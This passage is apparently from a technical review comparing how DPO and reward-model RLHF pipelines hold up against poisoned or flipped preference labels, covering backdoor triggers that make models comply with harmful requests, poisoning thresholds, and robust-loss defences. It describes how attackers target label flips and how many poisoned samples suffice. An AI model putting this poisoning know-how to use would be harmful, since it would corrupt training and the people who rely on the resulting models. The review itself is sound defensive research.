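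Other results in the paper do compare the pipelines on the same model. Qwen3 1.7B showed almost no effect under PPO with 10% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned, even though Sanderson and colleagues had also planted the backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 1% of DPO's comparisons lowered the average score of triggered answers from 1.14 to −5.23, as judged by a clean reward model. Poisoning 3% of the comparisons in the PPO pipeline hardly lowered it at all. (In both Llama runs, the fine-tuning data also contained a backdoor with a different trigger.)

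This is much better evidence against DPO than the contrast between 0.5% and 4%, because both pipelines used random poisons. But the training differed between them. DPO updated all the weights, while PPO used LoRA, and the team gave it a higher learning rate to compensate. β was also 0.1 for DPO but 0.3 for PPO.

The difference in β could greatly affect the results. Suppose the reference policy refuses a triggered request with odds of 148 to 1, and the poisoned comparisons produce a reward gap of 1 in favour of complying. At β = 0.1, the exactly optimal policy complies with odds of 148 to 1. At β = 0.3, it still refuses 84% of the time. With the same corrupted reward, the attack would look like a complete success in one pipeline and mostly a failure in the other. Sanderson and colleagues report no PPO runs at β = 0.1, the value at which Pathmanathan's team found similar results for both methods.

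The PPO runs changed behaviour considerably, so they cannot have been held near the reference policy. When the team poisoned 2% of the refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning, the model complied with over 90% of triggered requests before preference training. Clean PPO and clean DPO each then reduced compliance to almost nothing.

On Llama-3 8B, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons had little effect alone. When the team also poisoned 0.5% of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (about 22), the trigger made the final policy's answers clearly more harmful. The reward model had apparently learned the backdoor, but the policy had to produce some harmful answers before PPO could reinforce them. This fits the exposure argument but doesn't test it directly.

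It may also explain why Rando and Tramèr succeeded at 5% where Sanderson and colleagues failed. Rando and Tramèr's supervised fine-tuning data also contained the poisoned responses. They say that their attack works without this, so it can't be the whole explanation. Another possible reason is that Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning data included thousands of explicit refusals, which would have left PPO with fewer harmful answers to reward.

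DPO was also easier to corrupt when the fine-tuning data contained the same backdoor. Qwen3 1.7B complied with every triggered request when 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the comparisons were poisoned. The paper counts this as the same budget as poisoning 1.5% of the comparisons alone, but the two datasets differ in size. If the preference data had the usual 42,537 comparisons, the combined attack used about 450 poisoned examples, and the attack on the comparisons alone used about 640.

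The random thresholds for DPO show why percentages from different papers are hard to compare. Pathmanathan's team needed 4% to 5%, while Sanderson and colleagues needed 1.5% to 2% for the same type of attack on the same dataset. The two studies used different models, triggers, numbers of trained weights and definitions of success. If such choices can change the threshold for one method by a factor of two or three, they could also explain part of any gap between two methods tested in different studies.

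In image generators, by contrast, *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO was about as vulnerable to poisoned comparisons as reinforcement learning with a reward model. The comparisons taught text-to-image models to insert a chosen concept whenever the prompt mentioned a trigger. They were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning and, separately, to train the generator with a version of DPO. The paper reports that reinforcement learning amplified the corruption because each round of updates strengthened the reward model's slight bias, a feedback loop that DPO lacks.

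These attackers had more control than an annotator who only flips labels, because they supplied both images in each pair. A generator that refuses nothing may also produce the target concept more readily than a safety-trained chatbot produces a harmful answer, which would give reinforcement learning outputs to amplify from the start. So the protection that Sanderson and colleagues observed may depend on how rare the behaviour the attacker wants is before preference training.

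## What do other poisoning and label-noise experiments show?

Reward models are easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr reversed a reward model's preferences on triggered prompts by poisoning a random 0.5% of its training comparisons, and three other teams distorted reward models without using a trigger. The policies trained with those reward models did not always change accordingly.

### Damage to the reward model

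Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a set of 30,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. Their attacker flips labels to make the model score a chosen response above the others. The team used the hardest target, the response that a clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, gave a success rate of 100% and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

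They attribute this to the dataset, which contains many nearly identical responses. The attacker can concentrate the flips on comparisons that resemble the target, so the contamination rate is high near the target even though the overall rate is tiny. The result comes from a single run, and the attacks were weaker in two of three simulated robot-control tasks, where they succeeded only slightly more than half the time even with 10% of the labels flipped.

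In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) injected comparisons to make a model praise or criticise a chosen name, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer. They added 3,500 comparisons to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset built from Reddit votes, and 2,000 to the roughly 44,000 in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset, increasing the datasets' sizes by 1% and 4.6% respectively.

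The poisoned reward models, with 3 billion parameters, kept an accuracy of about 72% on ordinary Anthropic pairs and 73% on SHP. But they scored a planted reply above the one people had preferred 88% of the time on Anthropic's data and 90% on SHP. The Anthropic result is the stronger evidence of damage, because clean models scored the planted reply higher only 22% of the time there, compared with 65% on SHP.

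Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped labels to make answers longer, which raises costs for users who pay by the token. They used LLaMA-7B and 330,000 comparisons from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Their method, RankPoison, chooses which labels to flip to lengthen answers with little loss of safety. With 5% of the labels flipped, the reward model scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%. Its accuracy at picking the safer response fell by one percentage point.

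A developer who checked only held-out accuracy would probably have missed all three attacks.

### Damage to the policy

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and compared RankPoison with a simpler attack that also flipped 5% of the labels, but picked them at random from the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response.

| Labels flipped | Reward model prefers longer response | Reward model prefers safer response | Average answer from the policy | Harmful answers from the policy |
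|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 69.9% | 63 tokens | 7.4% |
| 5%, random | 46.1% | 69.9% | 74 tokens | 13.7% |
| 5%, RankPoison | 50.2% | 69.0% | 86 tokens | 9.9% |

The random flips did not change the reward model's safety accuracy, but the policy's harmful answers nearly doubled. The reward model and policy also diverged on length. A reward model trained for one epoch preferred long responses more strongly than one trained for two or three, but PPO produced the shortest answers when it used the one-epoch model. Wang and colleagues leave open whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better-behaved policy.

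At a contamination rate of 1%, neither attack made answers longer than the clean policy's in most cases. RankPoison needed at least 3%, and running PPO for more epochs made it more effective. Kusaka and colleagues later achieved the same goal with DPO models, lengthening their responses by flipping 5% of the labels.

Wu and colleagues changed the policy's behaviour with fewer flips. The clean policy chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. After the full pipeline was run on contaminated data, the policy chose that response 93% of the time at a contamination rate of 1%, and 99% of the time at 5%. For this behavioural test, the breakdown point of the reward-model pipeline is therefore at most 1%, well below the 3% to 5% from Rando and Tramèr's backdoors. But the test is much narrower, because it concerns one response rather than harmful requests in general. The team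 reports no policy results below 1%, so the 0.3% figure applies only to the reward model.

*Best-of-Venom* shows more of what happens between the two stages. For three rounds, the team sampled 32 replies per prompt from an 11-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on the reply with the highest reward. In 18 of 24 attacks, the mentions the attacker wanted increased over the rounds and ended up in at least 10% of the selected replies, which the team counted as success. Ten of the twelve attempts to plant praise for a name ended with that name in at least 95% of the selected replies, but in five of the other attacks the final share was 3% or less.

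Two measurements predicted most of the outcomes. With one exception, attacks succeeded only if the reward model favoured planted replies over preferred ones at least 83% of the time. They always succeeded if the language model produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its samples before the first round. At that frequency, a batch of 32 replies has an 83% chance of containing at least one mention for the reward model to select, compared with 15% at a frequency of 0.5%.

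The attackers had also put planted replies into the supervised fine-tuning data, which raised that starting frequency. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select among the poisoned policy's replies, few of the selected replies contained the mention the attackers wanted until most of the candidates did. The corrupted reward and how often the policy already produced the mention therefore both mattered. In Sanderson and colleagues' 2026 PPO experiments, a poisoned reward model likewise had little effect until the fine-tuning data also contained the backdoor.

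### Twenty-two models trained with DPO

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. The benchmark's two types of attack both add a trigger to the prompt.

In content injection, the attacker rewrites the preferred response so that it mentions a chosen name. The team did this to 3% of Anthropic's comparisons and measured how much more often the trained model used the name when the trigger was present. The effect varied widely between models. Averaged over four names, the increase was 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B, with a median of 21 across the models.

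In an alignment deterioration attack, the attacker swaps labels to make the model's answers worse on one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. With 5% of UltraFeedback poisoned, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points on triggered prompts, while honesty scores fell by no more than 12. Without the trigger, most models in both experiments scored within about two points of their clean versions.

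Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the effect of content injection rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In Llama 2, it fell from 67 points at 7 billion parameters to 12 at 13 billion. The trigger could matter more than model family or size. Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question, but 97 points more often when it was a word that didn't fit the context.

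Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency f rises roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the fitted line is

log f = 143r − 7.41

| Poisoned share | Predicted frequency of the name |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.5% | 0.12% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

They take the log-linear relation to mean that even a minimal amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically. For this model the formula implies something closer to the opposite, because the first 0.5% of poison adds almost nothing and most of the damage comes between 3% and 5%. The formula is also only approximate. For another name on the same model, it predicts a frequency of 189% at a poisoned share of 3%, so the real curve must flatten.

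The benchmark compares DPO with four related methods on Llama-2-7B. The numbers are average drops in helpfulness and harmlessness scores when the trigger is present.

| Method | Drop with trigger |
|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 |
| rDPO | 28.6 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 |
| SimPO | 27.6 |
| IPO | 22.7 |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) was the least affected, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to less overfitting. But the poisoned IPO model also differed most from its clean version when the trigger was absent, by 12 points on average, so the attack may have been less specific to the trigger rather than weaker. The paper describes rDPO, a variant of DPO designed for noisy labels, as more vulnerable, but in its results rDPO does slightly better than DPO on average. The gaps between DPO, rDPO, SLiC-HF and SimPO are too small to rank them confidently. All five methods fit the policy directly to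 the comparisons, so the results cannot show whether a separate reward model would have helped.

### How much random noise each method tolerates

Both DPO and reward models tolerate far more random label flips than targeted ones. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) raised the flip rate for DPO from 5% to 50% in five-point steps. They tested a 770-million-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and on answering requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They used a larger reward model to supply the true labels and to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting point.

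Raising the flip rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. DPO still improved the model at a flip rate of 45%, with a win rate above one half, but made it slightly worse at 50%.

Reward models show a similar pattern in later work. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) flipped up to half the labels in Anthropic's dataset and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma-2 with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels flipped and fell to chance only at 50%.

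The average reward gap shrank much earlier, halving at 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. In the 75-of-100 example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the gap halves at 23%, between these two values. Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. At a flip rate of 50%, the clean reward model scored the corrupted model's picks no higher than random ones. The corrupted model's own scores for its picks still rose with the number of responses, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen improvement.

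*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model falls to chance when 50% of the labels are flipped, which is expected because the labels then carry no information. The paper proposes an alternative that scores responses against written criteria. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing 25% of the labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 84.3% to 80.4%. This corruption is milder than flipping 25% of the labels, because many of the random labels are still correct by chance.

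The starting level of noise differs too. Gao and colleagues relabelled their data, so their curve starts with no errors by their own standard. A quarter of Anthropic's labels may already be wrong, in which case flipping 30% of them at random would bring the total to 40%. Wu recruited fifty people, who agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of the pairs they judged. The curve for reward models may therefore understate how much label noise they would tolerate if the original labels were clean.

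None of these experiments trains both pipelines on the same randomly flipped comparisons. The curves are similar, as one would expect if the two methods are close to the same logistic regression, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

### Why this tolerance does not extend to adversaries

Random flips below 50% shrink a majority without reversing it, given enough comparisons, as in the 75-of-100 example. An adversary, however, can aim every flip at one behaviour. If 90 of 30,000 comparisons bear on that behaviour and all have the right label, random noise at 30% corrupts only about 27 of them. An adversary who flips all 90 reverses the behaviour by changing 0.3% of the data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes such an attack, in which a training platform flips labels only on a chosen topic and the reward model learns the wrong preferences for it.

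Errors biased in one direction can be dangerous even without a precise target. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data with two kinds of noise, random flips and flips that favoured the shorter response. When the length-based flips reached 20%, Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO with an explicit model of label noise, did worse than plain DPO. A defence against one kind of noise can therefore make results worse under another. Such errors also happen by accident. According to Wenbin Wu, correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples, and nobody found the bug until months after release.

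The evidence is less clear on which flips do the most damage. Gao and colleagues found that noise concentrated on close pairs was about as harmful as uniform noise at the same overall rate, even though errors on near ties ought to be mild. Wu found it much worse. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to reward models learning mostly from close pairs.

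That result appears to conflict with Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack on DPO, which got its strength from poisoning the clearest pairs. The conflict may not be real, because they poisoned as little as 0.5% of the data to plant a specific backdoor, whereas Wu corrupted 30% with no specific goal. Still, an attacker cannot rely on one rule for choosing which labels to corrupt. Yang and colleagues propose approximate methods because finding the best set is so hard, and their guarantee for one of these methods depends on how similar the comparisons' effects on training are.

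### Counts and percentages

The success of some of these attacks may depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their percentage of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

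The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning, where planted examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many planted examples the attack needed. The dataset always contained as many refusals of harmful requests as planted examples, and the rest was harmless instructions. Enlarging it therefore added more harmless instructions but left half of the harmful requests poisoned, which helps to explain the result.

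This agrees with the arithmetic of local contamination rates and with the bounds that Nika and colleagues derived for preference data. The number of poisoned examples is the more stable measure when the clean data are unrelated to the attack, while their percentage of the dataset is more stable when honest comparisons contradict the attack.

Experiments on preference data have not properly tested whether the count or the share of poisoned examples matters. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of post-training, including Rando and Tramèr's and *PoisonBench*, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data to find out. *PoisonBench* varied the share in a dataset of fixed size, so the count changed with it.

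Results from two datasets in *Best-of-Venom* suggest that the number of planted comparisons may matter more than their share of the data. Reward models showed a similar preference for planted replies with 2,000 planted comparisons in the Anthropic data and 3,500 in SHP, although the shares differed by a factor of more than four and the counts by a factor of less than two. The count should matter more for a topic like Coca Cola because few honest comparisons mention it.

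RankPoison shows the opposite pattern. It made 73% of answers longer on the 330,000 PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons and 69% on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. If Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels both times, they used about 16,500 flips on the first dataset and 2,100 on the second, so the same percentage had similar effects despite very different counts. Almost every honest comparison contains some evidence about length, and an attacker has to outweigh more of it in a larger dataset. The datasets differed in too many other ways for either pair of results to show whether the count or the percentage matters more, but both pairs fit the theory. The count is probably the better measure for backdoors and rare topics, and the percentage for traits that appear throughout the dataset.

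## How can either pipeline be made to tolerate more bad comparisons?

A repair should reduce the influence of bad comparisons while keeping most of the information from good ones. Most repairs change the training loss or the weight of each comparison, and these apply to both reward models and DPO. Some other repairs are easier with a separate reward model, because developers can test it, inspect it or combine it with other reward models before using it to train a policy.

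### Losses that change the pull of a wrong label

Let g be the fitted reward gap in favour of the response that the label marks as preferred. On a clear pair with a wrong label, g is very negative. Under the ordinary loss, −log σ(g), a comparison pulls on g with strength σ(−g), which approaches 1 as g falls. Several variants of DPO use a different loss:

cDPO: −(1 − c) log σ(g) − c log σ(−g)

rDPO: [−(1 − c) log σ(g) + c log σ(−g)] / (1 − 2c)

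Dr. DPO: −β′ log(average of σ(g)^(1/β′) over the dataset)

IPO: (g/β − 1/(2β))²

Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes each label is right with probability 1 − c. rDPO subtracts the average amount that random flips at rate c would add to the loss. Dr. DPO gives less weight to comparisons that the fitted model predicts badly, and the constant β′ sets by how much. IPO, like least squares, penalises the squared distance from a target.

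Differentiating each loss gives its pull. The table uses c = 0.2 and β′ = 1, omits the Dr. DPO factor that all comparisons share, and scales IPO to match DPO at g = 0.

| Loss | Pull on g | Honest label, g = 3 | Mild flip, g = −1 | Extreme flip, g = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−g) | 0.05 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| cDPO | σ(−g) − c | −0.15 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| rDPO | σ(−g) + c/(1 − 2c) | 0.38 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
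| Dr. DPO | σ(g)^(1/β′) · σ(−g) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| IPO | ½ − g | −2.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Fujisawa and colleagues conclude that IPO's influence is unbounded, while the other four losses have bounded influence that never falls to zero. (Their table has a minus sign in cDPO and an extra σ in IPO, both apparently misprints.) The calculation above agrees except for Dr. DPO, whose influence falls to zero on extreme flips. Yang and colleagues derive the same weight for Dr. DPO, so it seems to be redescending.

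An unbounded influence function does not necessarily make a method fragile in practice. IPO was the least affected of the five methods in Fu and colleagues' benchmark. This may be because its target gap is only ½, so a gap of −10 may rarely occur.

The corrections in cDPO and rDPO have opposite effects on the reward gap. If randomly flipping 20% of the labels turns the 75-of-100 record into 65 wins to 35, plain DPO's reward gap falls from 1.10 to 0.62. rDPO restores it to 1.10, while cDPO shrinks it further, to 0.36. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same order in win rates when they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 30% of the labels flipped at random. Against DPO trained on clean labels, rDPO won 40.0% of comparisons, plain DPO 34.5% and cDPO 29.9%, although both corrected methods were given the true flip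 rate.

Neither correction protects against an adversary who flips a majority of the comparisons. Both give a reward gap with the same sign as the uncorrected one, so 26 flips still reverse the ranking.

### Hölder-DPO

Fujisawa and colleagues designed Hölder-DPO to be redescending. The idea is to replace log σ(g) with

(σ(g)^γ − 1) / γ

which approaches log σ(g) as γ approaches zero. By the chain rule, its gradient is σ(g)^γ times the gradient of log σ(g). Each comparison therefore keeps its usual direction, but its pull shrinks by the factor σ(g)^γ, a power of the probability that the model gives to the label.

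At γ = 2, the default, this factor is 0.072 for a mild flip at g = −1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for an extreme flip at g = −10. Multiplying the factor by the ordinary pull gives the mild flip a strength of 0.053, compared with 0.043 for an honest label at g = 3. A mild flip can therefore still outweigh an honest comparison that the model has already learned.

The actual training objective has a second term. Averaged over the dataset, it is

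−(1 + γ) σ(g)^γ + γ σ(g)^(1 + γ)

and its pull is proportional to σ(g)^γ · σ(−g)². This also falls to zero on extreme flips, but it creates a problem for pairs on which honest people disagree. At γ = 2 the pull is the same for g and −g, so in the 75-of-100 example a vote for A and a vote for B always pull equally hard. The 75 votes win at every value of the gap, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues. The loss has in effect treated the 25 honest minority votes as errors.

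After 26 flips, the gap grows in the wrong direction instead. The ordinary loss would have stopped at −0.04, nearly a tie. Dr. DPO has the same property at β′ = 1. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their objective coarsely approximates the divergence it comes from, and the exact version would not turn every majority into certainty.

Their guarantee rests on three assumptions that partly exclude this case. Fewer than half the labels may be flipped, some setting of the model must reproduce the true preferences, and flipped labels must be very unlikely under that setting, meaning that the average of σ(g)^γ over the flipped comparisons is close to zero. Flips on clear pairs satisfy the third assumption. On a true tie, both labels have probability one half, and no loss can separate the wrong label from the right one. An adversary who corrupts close pairs therefore violates the third assumption.

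Fujisawa and colleagues trained GPT2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, with between 10% and 40% of the labels randomly flipped. Hölder-DPO earned a higher average reward than DPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO, and its reward fell only slightly as more labels were flipped. At 40%, about 93% of the comparisons it identified as mislabelled really were. They also randomly flipped 40% of the labels in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the dataset's preferred answers.

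| Loss | Win rate, Ministral-8B | Win rate, NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

Hölder-DPO may be more useful for cleaning data than for training the final model. Plain DPO trained on Anthropic's dataset without the comparisons Hölder-DPO had flagged did better than Hölder-DPO trained on the full dataset. A developer could also fit a reward model to the cleaned data.

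### Dropping the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues' defence, Trim-K, makes no attempt to find the flipped labels. A flip shifts the gradient of log-linear DPO by βz, so the length of the feature difference z shows how much damage a flip could do, whether or not anyone has flipped the label. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the longest differences, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps them with reduced weight. Counting ranks from the longest difference down, a comparison of rank r ≤ K gets a weight of

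exp(−(K + 1 − r)/τ)

With the paper's settings of K = 48,000 and τ = 20,000, the top-ranked comparison keeps about 9% of its weight, and the 48,000th keeps nearly all of it.

Let s be the largest gradient shift that a single flip can still cause after trimming, and S the sum of the K largest shifts before trimming. For N comparisons, Trim-K's average gradient differs from that of clean DPO by at most

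(K · s + S)/N + K · s/(N − K)

The first part of the bound comes from discarding honest information, and the second comes from flips that the defence fails to discard. This bound is always larger than the one for undefended DPO, so the defence can show an advantage only in a sharper version that uses the actual gradients of the discarded comparisons instead of their largest possible size. The bound for Soft-Trim-K has the same two parts. Both bounds can then be converted into limits on how far the trained policy can move, but these limits are weak when the data contain little information about some direction in feature space.

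The team tested the defences on 160,000 Reddit comparisons, using a linear policy over fixed text features. Every scenario except the clean control had 30% of the labels flipped, either at random, on the pairs with the largest feature differences, or to push the policy towards a chosen target. The table gives the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns from clean data, so lower is better. The penalised methods add a ridge penalty on distance from the reference policy.

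| Method | No flips | Random | Longest differences | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO, penalised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K, penalised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

Trim-K works very well when the adversary flips exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. Under the targeted attack, the removed pairs included only 42% of the flips, and trimming alone did worse than no defence. The penalty produced most of the improvement, lowering the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding Trim-K lowered it further, to 0.118.

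rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Dr. DPO failed almost as badly, despite its redescending pull. Yang and colleagues explain that as the policy fits the flipped labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them become hard to predict and lose weight. A redescending loss discounts whatever disagrees with the current fit, so it helps only while the honest comparisons control the fit. Hölder-DPO should share this weakness, although Yang and colleagues did not include it.

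Trimming also increases divergence on clean data. With K set to 48,000 and no flipped labels, Trim-K had a divergence of 0.018 and Soft-Trim-K had 0.007. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. The penalised methods do worse than plain DPO when few labels are bad. On 6,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data, with 5% of the labels flipped by a targeted attack, the divergence, measured on two responses instead of 100, was 0.015 for plain DPO and 0.039 for the penalised methods. With 20% flipped, plain DPO did worse, at 0.083 compared with 0.065 to 0.066 for the penalised methods.

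### Preparing for the worst nearby dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation trains against the worst dataset within some distance of the observed one. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods. KLDPO gives extra weight to comparisons with a high loss, the opposite of what Dr. DPO does, and WDPO penalises sensitivity to small changes in the responses' features. Both did better than the other methods under the targeted attack, but their divergences from the clean solution stayed between 0.089 and 0.107 in all four scenarios, including the one without flips. A method that learns little from the labels would also diverge by a similar amount in every scenario.

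DPO-PRO, from Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, takes the prompts and responses as given and guards only against errors in the preference probabilities. It needs an estimate q of the share of annotators who prefer the first response. An imagined adversary may then move that share by up to

√(ρ · q(1 − q))

in whichever direction raises the loss, where the developer chooses ρ.

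Suppose 100 annotators vote on the same pair, 75 of them for A, and ρ = 0.1. DPO-PRO's adversary can lower A's share from 0.75 to 0.61, which reduces the fitted gap from 1.10 to 0.46. After 10 real flips the gap is zero, and it stays zero until the 41st flip reverses the ranking. Under the plain loss, the 26th flip reverses it. While the gap is zero, the policy keeps the reference policy's preference for this pair. DPO-PRO is therefore harder to reverse, but an attacker can cancel the learned preference with far fewer flips than under the plain loss.

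Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so q is either 0 or 1. Unless the developer smooths the labels first, the adversary cannot change anything, and DPO-PRO reduces to ordinary DPO.

### Estimating a weight for every comparison

Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, estimates which labels to trust while it trains. Each comparison has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the model gives the observed label a probability of

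w · σ(g) + (1 − w) · σ(−g)

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At w = ½ the comparison has no effect, and at w = 0 it counts with its label reversed. Any weight below 1 makes the influence redescending, as long as the weight stays fixed. At w = 0.9, the influence of an extreme flipped comparison (g = −10) drops from 1 to about 0.0004.

The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between updating the weights and the policy. A penalty keeps each weight w at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough relative to the typical spread of the fitted gaps. Without the penalty, reversing every preference and treating every label as wrong would fit the data equally well. The choice between these two explanations depends on the initial fit. Luo and colleagues therefore assume in their guarantees that this fit points in roughly the right direction, and they warn that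 a minority of flipped labels tied to some feature can prevent this.

A single label also carries limited information. Even if the true reward gap d is known and half of such labels are flipped, the best possible test wrongly classifies a label as honest or flipped with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the lower-reward response wins 27% of comparisons at a reward gap of 1, 5% at a gap of 3 and 0.005% at a gap of 10. Identifying every flipped label in a dataset of n comparisons requires gaps of order log n, which is about 11 for Anthropic's 42,537 comparisons. Real preferences are rarely that certain, so no method can find all the wrong labels in such data from one vote per pair.

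In simulations that flipped labels only on clear pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the honest comparisons. But on a language model, with 10% to 30% of 19,852 labels flipped at random, it found only about 30% of the flips and wrongly flagged 11% to 13% of the honest comparisons. The policy still beat DPO trained on clean labels when a reward model judged the answers.

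| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, an earlier method that mixes each label with its reverse, did as well as RW-DPO, even though Luo and colleagues found its corrections spread evenly over flipped and unflipped comparisons. This makes it doubtful that finding flips explains the gain. Both methods also beat DPO on unaltered labels, so some of the benefit probably comes from less overfitting in general. The formal guarantees do not cover the settings used for the language model, and none of the flips in that experiment were adversarial.

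### The same repairs for a reward model

Every loss in this section depends on a comparison only through the gap g. To use one for a reward model, a developer replaces the gap in implicit reward with the gap in reward-model scores. The σ(g)^γ factor and RW-DPO's weights then work the same way. Trim-K removes the same comparisons in both log-linear pipelines, because β multiplies every feature difference equally and doesn't change their order.

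Researchers have already applied such repairs to both pipelines. Luo and colleagues say that R3M, their method for learning from corrupted human feedback, extends to DPO. It estimates a separate correction to the reward gap of each suspect comparison. Kim and colleagues cite a distributionally robust method whose designers applied it to both DPO and the two-stage pipeline. Because the equivalence proof also covers these losses, an experiment that compares robust DPO with an ordinary reward model, or ordinary DPO with a robust reward model, measures the effect of the repair rather than the effect of the pipeline.

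With neural networks the two can differ, because the shift a flip causes changes with the weights. Yang and colleagues tested a small nonlinear policy under a targeted 30% attack. The penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.141. Adding Trim-K reduced it to 0.115, and recomputing the ranking every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

### Testing a reward model before using it

A developer can test a reward model on trusted comparisons before training a policy against it. If the reward model fails, the developer can discard it, losing only the work of fitting it. With DPO, the developer can use the same comparisons to test the implicit reward, but only after training the policy.

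The trusted comparisons must cover whatever the attacker wanted to change. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and flipped the labels that mattered most for safety. The table gives the accuracy of their one-billion-parameter model on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

| Labels flipped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
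| 0.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 89.1% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 91.3% |

A test of chat ability alone would have missed the damage. About 200 trusted safety comparisons would probably have revealed it even at 0.5%, because the drop was nine percentage points and the sampling error on that many comparisons is about two. Ordinary comparisons, however many were used, would not expose a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's, because their reward models stayed accurate whenever the trigger was absent.

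Passing the test doesn't guarantee a safe policy. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, randomly flipping comparisons left the reward model's safety accuracy unchanged, while the policy's harmful answers nearly doubled. Developers who use either pipeline still have to test the final policy's answers.

### Inspecting a reward model's features

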